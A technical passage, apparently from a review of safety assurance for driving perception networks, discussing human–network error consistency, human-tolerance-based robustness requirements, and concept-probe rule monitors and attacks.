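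On the cue conflict images, $\kappa$ was 0.331 between people but 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. A score near zero is strong evidence of different strategies, because observers who use the same strategy should find the same images hard. But different strategies can produce the same errors, so a high score is weaker evidence of a shared strategy.

The networks were far more consistent with one another than with people. The highest value, 0.793, was for two networks with different architectures and very different depths (121 and 18 layers). This matters for the common cause analysis described earlier, because a team that installs two camera networks with different architectures as backups for each other could find that both miss the same pedestrians. However, all of these networks had learned from the same image collection and received the same images, so the result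 does not show how independent a camera network and a lidar network are.

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist and a network labels the same pedestrian as part of the road, the measure counts this as agreement. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports misclassification agreement, how often two observers choose the same class when both are wrong.

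Another problem is that unequal accuracy limits $\kappa$. If people are right on 98% of images and a network on 70%, their $\kappa$ cannot exceed about 0.09, even if the network fails on every image that people get wrong. If one observer makes no errors and the other makes some, $\kappa$ is exactly 0. Klein and colleagues recommend test sets on which people are about 50% accurate, so that a network does not score as unlike people merely because it is more accurate.

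### Texture bias and newer networks

The cue conflict images come from "ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture", a 2019 paper by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues whose findings are among the best known in machine vision. When shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, people mostly answered "cat", while convolutional networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection tended to answer "elephant". The result gave engineers a simple explanation for the mismatch, which is that people recognize objects by shape and networks by texture.

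Researchers now dispute that account. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) tests it by suppressing individual kinds of feature under controlled conditions, while *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) examines the reliability of the test itself. Mahner and colleagues also found dimensions for roundness, boxiness and tube shapes in VGG-16, so at least one such network represents basic shapes. A test that forces a choice between shape and texture measures which one the network favours, and a network that favours texture can still represent shape.

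Much of the evidence on whether newer networks err more like people comes from the dataset of *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), which contains images with 17 kinds of distortion, such as noise and reduced contrast, and answers from people and 52 networks. Klein and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of these trials and recalculated $\kappa$ to get a confidence interval. The gap between people and networks remained, but many reported differences between individual networks did not. Even with 400 images, the 95% interval for one pair of observers is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the whole gap between people and networks.

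Xu and colleagues used the same image set but grouped the images differently. Blur and noise at a given level are not equally difficult, so they ranked 65 combinations of distortion and strength by how much each lowered human accuracy compared with undistorted images. The ranking separated into four groups, and in the hardest group people performed no better than chance. People also made few consistent errors there, so a network's low agreement with them on those images reveals little.

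On moderately and severely distorted images, vision-language models, which map images and text into one shared space, were the most consistently human-like in their errors. Whether convolutional networks or vision transformers were more human-like depended on the severity of the distortion, but the paper's abstract and introduction are inconsistent about which was ahead on which images. No network was nearly as consistent with people as people are with one another. On moderately distorted images, several networks did approach the human level of misclassification agreement, meaning that when a network and a person were both wrong, they tended to give similar wrong answers. However, these networks were still often wrong on different images than people were.

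### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Some physically different mixtures of light look the same to people. Vision scientists call such stimuli metamers, and *MAME* applies the term to any physically different inputs that a given system, human or artificial, processes as equivalent. A network's metamers show which differences its representation discards.

To make a model metamer, researchers record a network's activations at one layer for an ordinary photograph, then start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the activations at that layer match. Every later layer receives almost the same numbers for both images, so the network gives almost the same output. The researchers show the new image to people and count how often they assign it to the original category. If people shared the network's invariances, meaning the differences between images that it ignores, they would recognise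 the image. If they rarely do, the network discards information that people need.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used this method on models of vision and hearing and concluded that networks and people have different invariances. MAME uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers. The MAME paper reports clear mismatches in low-level processing and closer alignment at higher levels.

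A proof of local robustness does not rule out this divergence, because a metamer can differ from the photograph in nearly every pixel. A network could be proven locally robust for every pedestrian in a test set and still output "pedestrian" for a pattern in which nobody would see a person. But the method constructs such patterns deliberately, so its score does not estimate how often similar patterns would occur on a road.

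### Whether alignment makes failures rarer or more predictable

Engineers might hope that a network with a more human-like representation would fail less often. Muttenthaler and colleagues offer the most direct support, because they used extra training to change the alignment of existing networks and then measured the effect. They began with SigLIP, a network trained on images and text, and fitted a simple transformation of its vectors to human answers. This raised its odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. They then used the transformed network as a teacher, training several other networks to reproduce its answers for ten million new triplets.

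Retraining improved the networks' accuracy in 32 of 40 cases across ten image collections with only one labelled example per class. It also improved accuracy on four benchmarks in which the test images come from different subgroups than the training images. On a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, every network improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Safety engineers worry about performance on this kind of unfamiliar data. But the retrained networks also learned from a strong teacher model, so the human judgements may not account for the whole improvement.

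Other results show that performance and human-likeness do not always go together. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared four models with people on a two-way classification task. Even where all the participants agreed, the models matched them in only 45.3% to 54.5% of cases, which is about chance. Training a network to resist attacks evidently does not always give it human categories. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) scored networks on silhouettes both by the true class and by the most common answer of ten people, and the two scores diverged. Neither result contradicts Muttenthaler and colleagues, who found that more alignment brought more robustness, but they show that an engineer cannot infer one from the other.

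Predictability is a different benefit, since engineers can plan for failures they expect. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared each network's uncertainty about a triplet with how long people took to answer it, assuming that people answer hard triplets more slowly. For broad categories, the correlation was between about 0 and 0.18 before the extra training and about 0.5 afterwards. This closer match should make it easier to anticipate where the retrained networks will have difficulty, but it doesn't show that people can predict the networks' errors. A direct test would be to have engineers predict which images aligned and unaligned networks will get wrong, then compare their success on the two kinds.

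Shared errors can reduce safety when a person supervises the system. In the earlier example, a driver and a network that are each right 90% of the time would both miss 10 objects in 1,000 if their errors were independent. At a $\kappa$ of 0.17 they would both miss 25, and at a $\kappa$ of 1 they would both miss 100. The most useful network for a supervised system is accurate and fails where the driver does not. If the system is unsupervised, predictable errors help engineers restrict the ODD, but they do not protect a pedestrian whom the network overlooks for the same reasons a person would.

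Which networks count as human-like also depends on the measure. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, led the Brain-Score benchmark, which ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. But Geirhos and colleagues found that CORnet-S's error consistency with people was 0.066, almost the same as ResNet-50's. Across networks, they found at most a weak relation between error consistency and the Brain-Score measures. A claim that a perception network is "aligned with human vision" therefore means little in a safety argument unless it specifies the measure, the layer and the images.

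### From single objects to street scenes

The choice of test images can create a difference between people and networks. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. At that threshold, a slight further reduction lowered human recognition by 71 percentage points but algorithms' recognition by only 14. The researchers concluded that people rely on critical features that the algorithms lacked. When others used a network to determine the crops, recognition dropped by a fairly large amount for the network and a small amount for people, so each was most sensitive near its own threshold.

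Most of the experiments on similarity and shared errors use photographs of one main object, and street scenes differ from these in ways that affect every measure. A participant who must choose among 16 categories cannot answer that nothing is there, but "no object" is the most dangerous wrong answer a detector such as DETR can give about a pedestrian. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not account for context when they judge similarity. Context matters a great deal on a road, where a person at a kerb and the same person in the middle of a lane call for different responses. A detector also computes many vectors for each frame, so an engineer would have to decide which one represents the pedestrian before comparing anything.

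Of the methods described here, error consistency is the easiest to transfer. For each annotated pedestrian in a set of frames, an engineer can record whether the network detected the pedestrian and whether a person did after a brief glimpse. But people with enough time find nearly all pedestrians in clear images, which leaves too few human errors to compare. To lower human accuracy to the recommended 50%, the engineer would have to shorten the glimpse or degrade the images, and would then be testing the network in conditions unlike most of its driving. Lidar adds another obstacle, because people do not perceive the world as a cloud of points. They can judge only a picture drawn from the points, so the result would also depend on how the picture was drawn.

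## Requirements based on what people can still recognise

Measures such as error consistency show how far a network departs from people, but not how much departure is acceptable. Researchers in Toronto and Waterloo turned the comparison into a requirement that a network can meet or fail. A change to an image that does not affect people's decisions about it should not affect the network's decisions either. The test treats the network as a black box, so nobody has to know which features it uses.

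The idea first appeared in a position paper by Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*. They tried it on a street image with the object detector YOLO v4. According to a formula that predicts what people can see, random noise with a variance of up to 0.067 is invisible in that image. With noise at a variance of 0.001, YOLO labelled a sign as a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the original image. Finding the car is an improvement, but it also breaks the requirement, because invisible noise should not add or remove detections.

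Local robustness, the formal property described earlier, also limits the size of a change. Researchers usually set the limit so low that people can hardly see the change. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) instead based the limit on an experiment with people and got a far larger one. In exchange, they stopped requiring that the output stay the same for every change within the limit. Their requirements compare averages, which engineers can estimate by sampling.

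### Measuring the change in an image

The settings of an image-editing function are a poor measure of what a person sees. Brightening a dark photograph makes its objects easier to recognise, while the same setting can wash out a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore used two formulas that predict how a changed image looks to a person, given the original. The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) is infinite if people cannot see the change. Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) is 1 if the changed image looks as good as the original, lower if it looks worse and higher if it looks better. Together they define the visual change between an image $x$ and its changed version $x'$:

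$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{VSNR}(x,x') = \infty \text{ or } \mathrm{VIF}(x,x') > 1 \\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one photograph of a car, changing the brightness produced a visual change of 0.507, and a strong blur produced 0.985. VIF works for changes that locally weaken the signal or add noise to it, such as blur, frost and changes of contrast, but not for rotated images or moved objects.

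### Correctness-preservation and prediction-preservation

The first requirement, correctness-preservation, concerns performance:

$$m(f, f^*, P_{T,t_c}) \;\geq\; m(f, f^*, P_X)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $f^*$ gives the true labels and $m$ is a performance measure such as accuracy. $P_X$ is the distribution of original images, and $P_{T,t_c}$ is the distribution of images after the transformation $T$, restricted to a visual change of at most $t_c$. Up to $t_c$, people perform as well as they do on the originals. The network must do at least as well on the changed images as on the originals.

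Prediction-preservation needs no true labels, which makes it usable on data that nobody has annotated:

$$s(f, P_{T,t_p}) \;\geq\; s(f, P_{T,\epsilon}), \qquad s = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[d(f(x), f(x'))\right]$$

For a classifier, $d$ is 0 if the network gives both versions of an image the same class and 1 if it does not, so $s$ is the share of images whose class stays the same. The limit $t_p$ again comes from people. The target on the right-hand side is the network's own consistency on the least changed images, those with a visual change of at most $\epsilon$. These images are used because comparing each original with itself would always give a consistency of 1, which a network may be unable to match.

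Hu and colleagues illustrate both requirements with three photographs and six versions of them at different brightness. The classifier ResNet50 was right on one of the three originals and two of the six changed versions, the same proportion, so it met correctness-preservation. It kept its answer on all three of the least changed versions (100%) but on only five of the six overall (83%), so it failed prediction-preservation. Since its accuracy stayed the same, the one answer that changed must have gone from one wrong label to another.

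The example also shows that a network can satisfy the first requirement while being wrong two times out of three, because the requirement only rules out getting worse. Engineers need a separate minimum for performance on unchanged images.

### Choosing changes from a hazard checklist

Hu and colleagues wanted to test only changes that could plausibly cause an accident, so they selected the changes with CV-HAZOP, the catalogue of critical situations. In a HAZOP analysis, experts go through a process step by step and apply a fixed set of guide words to each quantity to ask what would happen if it deviated from the plan. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) did this for computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*, dividing the process into light sources, the medium that the light crosses, objects, the observer (usually a camera) and the algorithm. Zendel and colleagues later reported that nine experts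 spent a year on the analysis.

For example, the location "light sources", the quantity "number" and the guide word "where else" produce an entry about lights in an unexpected arrangement. According to Hu and colleagues' annotated version of the checklist, an algorithm that relies on a characteristic arrangement then fails. This failure closely resembles that of the hypothetical network that depends on street lamps to find pedestrians.

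There is some evidence that the listed hazards matter. Zendel and colleagues tested six algorithms for stereo vision, which estimates distance from two camera images, and found that the algorithms did clearly worse at the hazards than on average. They did not test networks that recognise objects.

Hu and colleagues kept 954 of the checklist's 1,470 entries. They dropped those about the algorithm itself, the number of cameras and changes over time, none of which a single edited image can represent. They then took 50 transformations from two software libraries. Of these, 45 matched a remaining entry and 31 could vary continuously in strength. Many of the 31 matched the same entry, so they kept one per entry, which left eight.

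The tests cover only eight of the checklist's 954 entries, and the arrangement of the lights is not among them. The checklist lets an assessor see which hazard each test represents, but how much of the list the tests cover depends on the available image-editing functions. *What to Check* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022), a second paper from the group, is about selecting transformations.

### The experiment with people

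About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants then answered "car" or "not car". A noise pattern shown between images limited further processing in the brain. For each transformation, Hu and colleagues made 1,000 pairs of original and changed photographs from ImageNet, and five people judged each image. This produced 40,000 answers for changed images and as many for originals.

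To estimate the thresholds, they grouped the answers into intervals of visual change, smoothed the resulting curve, and used a binomial test to find the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. They estimated $t_p$ the same way, using the consistency of the answers.

A test of this kind depends on the amount of data. Suppose people are right on 95% of the originals and on 90% of the images in one interval. With 200 answers in the interval, the drop is significant at the 5% level. With 20 answers it is not, and the interval would count as tolerated. A small experiment therefore tends to make the human range look too wide, which makes the requirement on the network too strict. (Smoothing across intervals reduces this effect.)

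The table shows the thresholds for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are much smaller and blurrier. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with four transformations.

| Transformation | ImageNet $t_c$ | ImageNet $t_p$ | CIFAR-10 $t_c$ | CIFAR-10 $t_p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of colour values (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | | |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | | |
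| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | | |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | | |

For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text gives 0.8 and 0.86, but its table of thresholds gives 0.87 for both. The values above are from the table.

People can evidently tell cars from other things in badly degraded photographs. The threshold of visual change at which they begin to fail varies widely, from 0.48 for colour jitter to 0.98 for blur. Visual change alone therefore does not measure difficulty, and each transformation needs its own experiment.

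For contrast, people's answers began to shift at a $t_p$ of only 0.28, although their accuracy held until 0.77. This can happen if about as many wrong answers become right as right answers become wrong. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph, so human consistency compares the answers of different people, while a network's consistency compares its own answers with each other. The human baseline includes the same disagreement between people, which partly offsets this difference.

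Hu and colleagues checked whether the thresholds depend on the particular photographs by recalculating the curves from two random subsets, each with 60% of the images. These curves agreed with those from the full set within their margins of error, but this is mild evidence because each subset contains most of the full set. They also state that the thresholds do not transfer to a different kind of image. In the table, the JPEG threshold falls from 0.94 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, and the consistency threshold for contrast rises from 0.28 to 0.86. They expect a set of thresholds to be reusable for road scenes from one area, taken with cameras of the same resolution and image quality. A manufacturer that changed its camera might have to repeat the experiment.

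### Thirteen networks, none of which passed

To test a network, Hu and colleagues drew 200 batches of 50 images and changed each image by a random amount within the tolerated range. For ResNet50 and Gaussian noise, accuracy was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on the noisy images. The gap was 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. The requirement holds with 95% confidence only if the upper end of the confidence interval is zero or less:

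$$0.0045 + 1.645 \times 0.0061 \approx 0.0145 > 0$$

ResNet50 therefore failed correctness-preservation. It failed prediction-preservation as well, where the same calculation gives $0.0011 + 1.645 \times 0.0045 \approx 0.0085$.

None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. This result overstates how poorly they performed, because with a standard deviation of 0.0061, a network passes only if it is a percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. ResNet50 had less than half a point left to gain, so even a perfect score on the noisy images would not have been enough unless the standard deviation had also shrunk, as it would with larger batches.

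The ImageNet classifiers' accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, and a few of them were slightly more consistent than required. On CIFAR-10, the largest drop was 8 points, when the contrast was changed.

Small average gaps can still matter on the road if failures cluster near the limit of what people tolerate, as the hypothetical street-lamp network's misses clustered on unlit roads. On a frosty morning, nearly every camera frame may be near that limit. Hu and colleagues sampled each transformation's settings uniformly and acknowledge that the right distribution depends on where the vehicle operates.

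They also compared their results with two established benchmarks, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which apply each kind of corruption at five preset strengths. The rankings often differed. For JPEG compression, a CIFAR-10 classifier called RLAT came first of seven on the benchmark but fifth on correctness-preservation. Another classifier came second on both measures but last on prediction-preservation, so it was often right on compressed images, but its answers changed more than those of the others. The paper's text overstates RLAT's weakness by placing it at the bottom for every transformation, but the results table ranks it first on prediction-preservation for JPEG. The rankings of the ImageNet classifiers are less meaningful because the differences can be very small. For Gaussian noise, all of them lie within 0.13 percentage points on prediction-preservation, while the standard deviation for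 ResNet50 alone is 0.45 points.

### Failures that preserve the answer

Both requirements compare how a network handles an image with how it handles a degraded version, so they miss several of the failures described earlier. A network that mistakes the woman with the bicycle for a cyclist in the original image and in every blurred or darkened version satisfies prediction-preservation. A network that relies on street lamps can also pass, because darkening a photograph does not remove the lamp near the pedestrian.

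The 2020 position paper leaves such cases open. It restricts the method to changes that engineers can define as a transformation, which excludes, for example, a change of a pedestrian's clothes. Shadows that cover part of an object are another open question, since people often recognise the object even when much of its structure is hidden. A team needs different images to test whether a network handles a guitar next to a monkey or a bicycle next to a pedestrian, and a list of scene attributes for choosing them.

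Another limitation is that the principle requires the network to ignore what people ignore, but not to notice what they notice. If noise hides every trace of a car from human viewers and the network still outputs "car", it violates neither requirement, because the change lies outside the tolerated range. Model metamers are extreme cases of this kind.

Within its limits, the method has an advantage over local robustness because it covers frost, blur and poor light at strengths that drivers meet, and has a justified maximum for each. A safety engineer can defend "the network must cope with as much frost as people do" more easily than a bound on pixel values chosen for convenience.

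### Human ability as a standard

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested how well the human standard fits. They replaced the single threshold with a curve of accuracy over the whole range of visual change, from 0 to 1. The study had 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of corruption, 16 object categories and 21 networks. Two scores compare the curves:

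$$\mathrm{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{A^{h>m}}{A^{h}}, \qquad \mathrm{MRSI} = \frac{A^{m>h}}{A^{m}}$$

$A^h$ and $A^m$ are the areas under the human and network curves. $A^{h>m}$ is the area by which people are ahead, and $A^{m>h}$ is the area by which the network is ahead. If the human area is 0.80, and people lead by 0.10 on mildly changed images while the network leads by 0.02 on severely changed ones, the network's area is 0.72. Its HMRI is 0.875 and its MRSI is about 0.03. An HMRI of 1 means that the network is at least as good as people at every level of image change.

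No network reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy under Gaussian noise. The best three fell short of human accuracy at small visual changes but exceeded it once the change passed 0.85, and their answers were at least as consistent as people's over the whole range. Shen and colleagues found the largest remaining gaps for blur.

A requirement that covers only conditions in which people can recognise objects leaves out conditions in which a machine still could. Lidar emits its own light, so a standard based on how well people recognise pedestrians in the dark would be very easy for it to meet. Showing people each image for only 200 milliseconds may weaken the requirement further. Researchers use this limit to make the comparison with a network fair, but a driver who can look at a blurred shape for a whole second probably tolerates more blur than the thresholds suggest. However, Hu and colleagues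 concede that human performance may seem too hard for networks to match, and suggest addressing this by training on images from the whole range that people tolerate.

Shen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by retraining a standard ResNet-50 on images generated from about 12,000 ImageNet photographs. Under glass blur, which distorts an image as uneven glass would, the network's HMRI for accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.77. Retraining on frost and median blur helped too. Since the training and test images were made with the same corruption functions, the gain does not show that the network would cope better with a real frosted windscreen.

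Their results also reduce the number of human experiments needed. People performed about equally well under four kinds of noise, and likewise under five kinds of blur, so one measured curve can serve a whole group. The networks' performance did differ within a group. For example, at high levels of noise, they did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise. An engineer can therefore reuse the human data across a group but has to test the network on every kind of corruption in it. To find such groups, Shen and colleagues asked participants whether two images had undergone the same corruption, which took about 5 minutes instead of the roughly 5.5 hours of a full experiment.

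### From whole images to detected objects

A vehicle needs to know where each pedestrian is, which a car-or-not-car classifier cannot tell it. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the method by splitting object detection into finding objects and classifying the ones found. Precision, the share of reported objects that are correct, then becomes a product:

$$\text{Precision}_{\text{detection}} = \text{Precision}_{\text{localisation}} \times \text{Precision}_{\text{classification given localisation}}$$

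They measure the human range for each part separately and set the detector a requirement for each. They prove that a detector that meets both requirements also meets the overall detection requirement, because the product of two factors cannot fall if neither factor falls. However, a detector can meet the overall requirement without meeting both separate ones. If frost raised localisation precision from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowered classification precision from 0.80 to 0.77, the product would still rise from 0.72 to 0.73, hiding the drop in classification precision.

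Precision does not count pedestrians whom the detector misses. According to the supplementary page *Reliability Requirements*, the researchers account for them by also testing recall, the share of real objects that people find. They base the human thresholds on whichever of the two measures gives the smaller tolerated range.

Scoring localisation and classification separately shows differences that a single score hides. Two detectors both had an average precision of 0.39 for people in PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection. When rated from 0 to 1 on how well they satisfied each requirement, the first scored 0.77 for localisation and 0.84 for classification, and the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. A vehicle that brakes for any object in its path might do better with the second. The first would have been more useful to Uber's 2018 system, which used a road user's class to predict its path.

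The human data for detection are limited to artificial frost and changes of brightness, according to a second supplement, *Human Experiment*. The follow-up studies also share authors with the original one. *RBT4DNN* (2025), a paper on testing networks against written requirements, cites the 2022 method, but nobody seems to have independently repeated the human experiments yet.

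## Checking rules over concepts read from the network's layers

A network can meet requirements based on human tolerance and still rely on the wrong features. Engineers also know rules about parts of a scene, and a correct output should follow them. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, gives the example "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". An ordinary detector has no "eye" class, so engineers can't check this rule on its outputs. But its intermediate layers may compute something that corresponds to an eye, and engineers can test for that with a concept probe.

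### From labelled examples to a truth value

To build a probe for "octagonal", an engineer collects some images with an octagon and some without. (Another option is to define the concept through text, with a vision-language model.) The engineer feeds the images to the finished network, records the representation at one chosen layer, and fits a small linear classifier to those numbers:

$$f_c(x) = \sigma\left(v_c \cdot a(x) + b_c\right)$$

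Here $a(x)$ is the layer's representation of image $x$, and $b_c$ is an offset. The vector $v_c$, called the concept embedding or concept activation vector, holds one weight for each number in $a(x)$. The function $\sigma$ maps the weighted sum plus the offset to a value between 0 and 1. For a layer with only two numbers, if $a(x) = (2, 1)$, $v_c = (1.5, -1)$ and $b_c = 0$, the weighted sum is 2 and the probe's output is about 0.88. Fitting the probe does not change the network's own weights.

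For a concept that occupies only part of an image, such as an arm, researchers apply the same probe weights at every position in the layer. This produces a coarse map of where the probe responds.

### What a score for a rule means

A rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign" combines two probe outputs with one class output. In classical logic, each output must be true or false, so an engineer would have to round 0.51 up and 0.49 down. Fuzzy logic uses the values between 0 and 1 as they are and replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. "Not A" becomes $1 - A$, but "and" and "or" each have several versions.

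Suppose the probes give 0.9 for red and 0.8 for octagonal, and the network gives 0.3 for stop sign. If implication means "not A, or B", three common versions of it give three different scores.

| Version | Red and octagonal | Whole rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.80 | max(1 − 0.80, 0.3) | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 1 − 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.70 | min(1, 1 − 0.70 + 0.3) | 0.60 |

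With a pass threshold of 0.5, the same image run through the same network passes under Łukasiewicz logic, fails under Gödel logic and falls short of the threshold by 0.004 under product logic.

Longer rules make this worse. If a third probe finds the word "STOP" with a value of 0.8, the evidence for a stop sign gets stronger, and the network's 0.3 looks more like an error. But the Gödel score stays at 0.30, while the product score rises to 0.60 and the Łukasiewicz score to 0.80. In those two versions, each added condition lowers the value of "all of these are present", which raises the rule's score.

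The scores are not probabilities either. The product 0.72 would be the probability of a red octagon only if both probes were calibrated and redness and octagons occurred independently. A calibrated probe is right about 90% of the time when it outputs 0.9. On a road, redness and octagons mostly occur together, on stop signs. A threshold of 0.5 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a team has to choose a threshold by checking which scores coincide with real errors.

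### A rule about body parts

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, did this for the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. They used two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, and the photo collection COCO, in which annotators had marked people's eyes and joints. From these marks they drew circles and lines as labels for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. They then trained a probe for each body part and scored the rule at every pixel $p$:

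$$\text{IsBodyPart}(p) \rightarrow \text{IsPartOfAPerson}(p)$$

The score is low where a probe finds a body part but the detector drew no box for a person, which suggests that the detector missed someone. The check needs no labels once the probes exist and adds very little computation, so a vehicle could run it while driving.

The probes were weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the regions they marked and the labelled regions ranged from 0.18 for wrists to 0.44 for eyes in Mask R-CNN, and from 0.14 for ankles to 0.34 for eyes in EfficientDet. Crude labels may explain some of the low overlap.

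Schwalbe and colleagues counted an image as faulty if the detector missed a person who filled at least half of a 33-by-33-pixel window. Given one faulty and one sound image, the monitor gave the faulty one the higher alarm score about 63% of the time for Mask R-CNN and up to 70% for EfficientDet, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that a single rule can uncover a substantial proportion of detection errors. That seems generous for Mask R-CNN, whose best F1 score was 0.47. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty images found. The paper reports that 27.7% of images were faulty, which fits the Mask R-CNN results, and at that rate an alarm on every image would score 0.43.

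The monitor is more useful when it raises few alarms. For EfficientDet, the monitor with a strict threshold caught only about a tenth of the faulty images, but at least 95% of its alarms were correct.

The best threshold was consistently far from 0.5. At 0.5, the F1 score for EfficientDet was 0.42 with ordinary true-or-false logic and 0.59 with the best fuzzy version. With the best threshold for each, the scores were 0.75 and 0.76, so fuzzy logic helped mainly when nobody had tuned the threshold. The definition of implication also mattered. Some fuzzy logics define "A implies B" by the ratio of B to A, and these definitions produced many false alarms in preliminary tests. Suppose a probe gives 0.02 for "arm" and the detector gives 0.01 for "person". Both scores are close to zero, which indicates that neither is present. Defining the implication as "not A, or B" gives 0.98, while the ratio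 gives 0.50.

The rule's average score over all pixels was about 0.99 for Mask R-CNN and 0.98 for EfficientDet. These averages provide little evidence about safety, since most pixels presumably show no body part and satisfy the rule for that reason alone.

Schwalbe and colleagues also looked through the images with the lowest scores. Mask R-CNN tended to draw too small a box when something in front of a person split the visible body into pieces, and it seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. This may be the study's most practical result, because engineers can respond by collecting more images of partly covered faces. A list of missed pedestrians without a common description would not help them choose which images to collect.

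The rule can reveal a missed person only if the probe still finds a limb. If the network loses the information about a pedestrian in the dark before the layer that the probe reads, neither the probe nor the detector responds, so the missed person does not violate the rule. Schwalbe and colleagues also warn that assumptions about anatomy could lead to unfair safety guarantees, for instance if a rule required legs and a pedestrian had none.

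### Searching for images that break a rule

A monitor waits for violations to turn up. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, a position paper without experiments, proposed looking for them deliberately. They define a concept-based property as a set of implications that must all hold:

$$\varphi = \bigwedge_i (\alpha_i \Rightarrow \beta_i)$$

Each $\alpha_i$ is a list of concepts joined by "and", and each $\beta_i$ is a list of the network's classes joined by "or". Either list may contain negations. The search starts from an image $x$ that satisfies the property and looks for the smallest change $\epsilon$ after which the network's outputs and the probes' outputs together violate it:

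$$\min_{\epsilon}\; o(\epsilon) \quad \text{such that} \quad \left(f(x+\epsilon),\, f_C(x+\epsilon)\right) \not\models \varphi$$

Here $o$ measures the size of the change, $f$ is the network and $f_C$ stands for all the probes.

Their main theorem compares this with an ordinary adversarial attack, which only tries to change the class. Let $\mathcal{Y}^-_{l}$ be the set of class outputs that count as a success for an attack on class $l$. Then

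$$\mathcal{Y}^-_{\alpha \Rightarrow l} \subseteq \mathcal{Y}^-_{l}$$

An output breaks the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" when it does not label the image a stop sign but the probes for red and octagonal both still respond. An ordinary attack on a stop sign only has to remove the label. Every output that breaks the rule is therefore also a success for the ordinary attack, but a successful ordinary attack may not break the rule. If $\alpha$ contains no concepts, the two sets of outputs are the same, so ordinary attacks are a special case of attacks on rules.

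The theorem is about outputs. It does not show that fewer images lead to them or that a search will find those images faster. Examples from a smaller set could just as well be harder to find. Dankworth and Schwalbe hypothesized that the smaller set would make retraining more efficient, because each example found would expose a lapse in the network's logic.

An image can break the reverse rule, "not octagonal implies not stop sign", if the octagon probe no longer responds but the network still correctly answers "stop sign". An ordinary attack would miss such an image because the network classifies it correctly. The violation could mean that the network now bases its answer on something other than shape, or only that the change to the image made the probe miss the octagon.

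Dankworth and Schwalbe expected concepts to be easier to attack than the logic connecting them to the output, because probes are noisy. They proposed running separate attacks on the class, the concepts and the rule, then comparing the images each attack finds.

### Retraining on rule-breaking images

The experiments followed a year later in *Attack logics, not outputs*, where Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) tested five image classifiers on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. They also made a biased version of the traffic-sign data by pasting a small coloured rectangle at the left edge of each image, with a different colour for each class. A network trained on these images can classify them by the rectangle's colour instead of the sign, much as the hypothetical night-driving network relied on street lamps.

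Their rules included "a stop sign is octagonal, red and has the stop symbol, and anything with all three is a stop sign". They retrained each network on equal numbers of unchanged and attacked images. In one version, the attacked images came from an ordinary attack, and in another they came from the search for broken rules. As a control, a third version used images changed in the opposite direction, so that the rules held better than before. If any changed image helped as much as a rule-breaking one, the control would do as well as the version that used rule-breaking images.

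The table gives the F1 scores of the networks trained on the biased signs. The test images were apparently the original ones, without rectangles.

| Network | Before retraining | Ordinary attack | Rule-breaking | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
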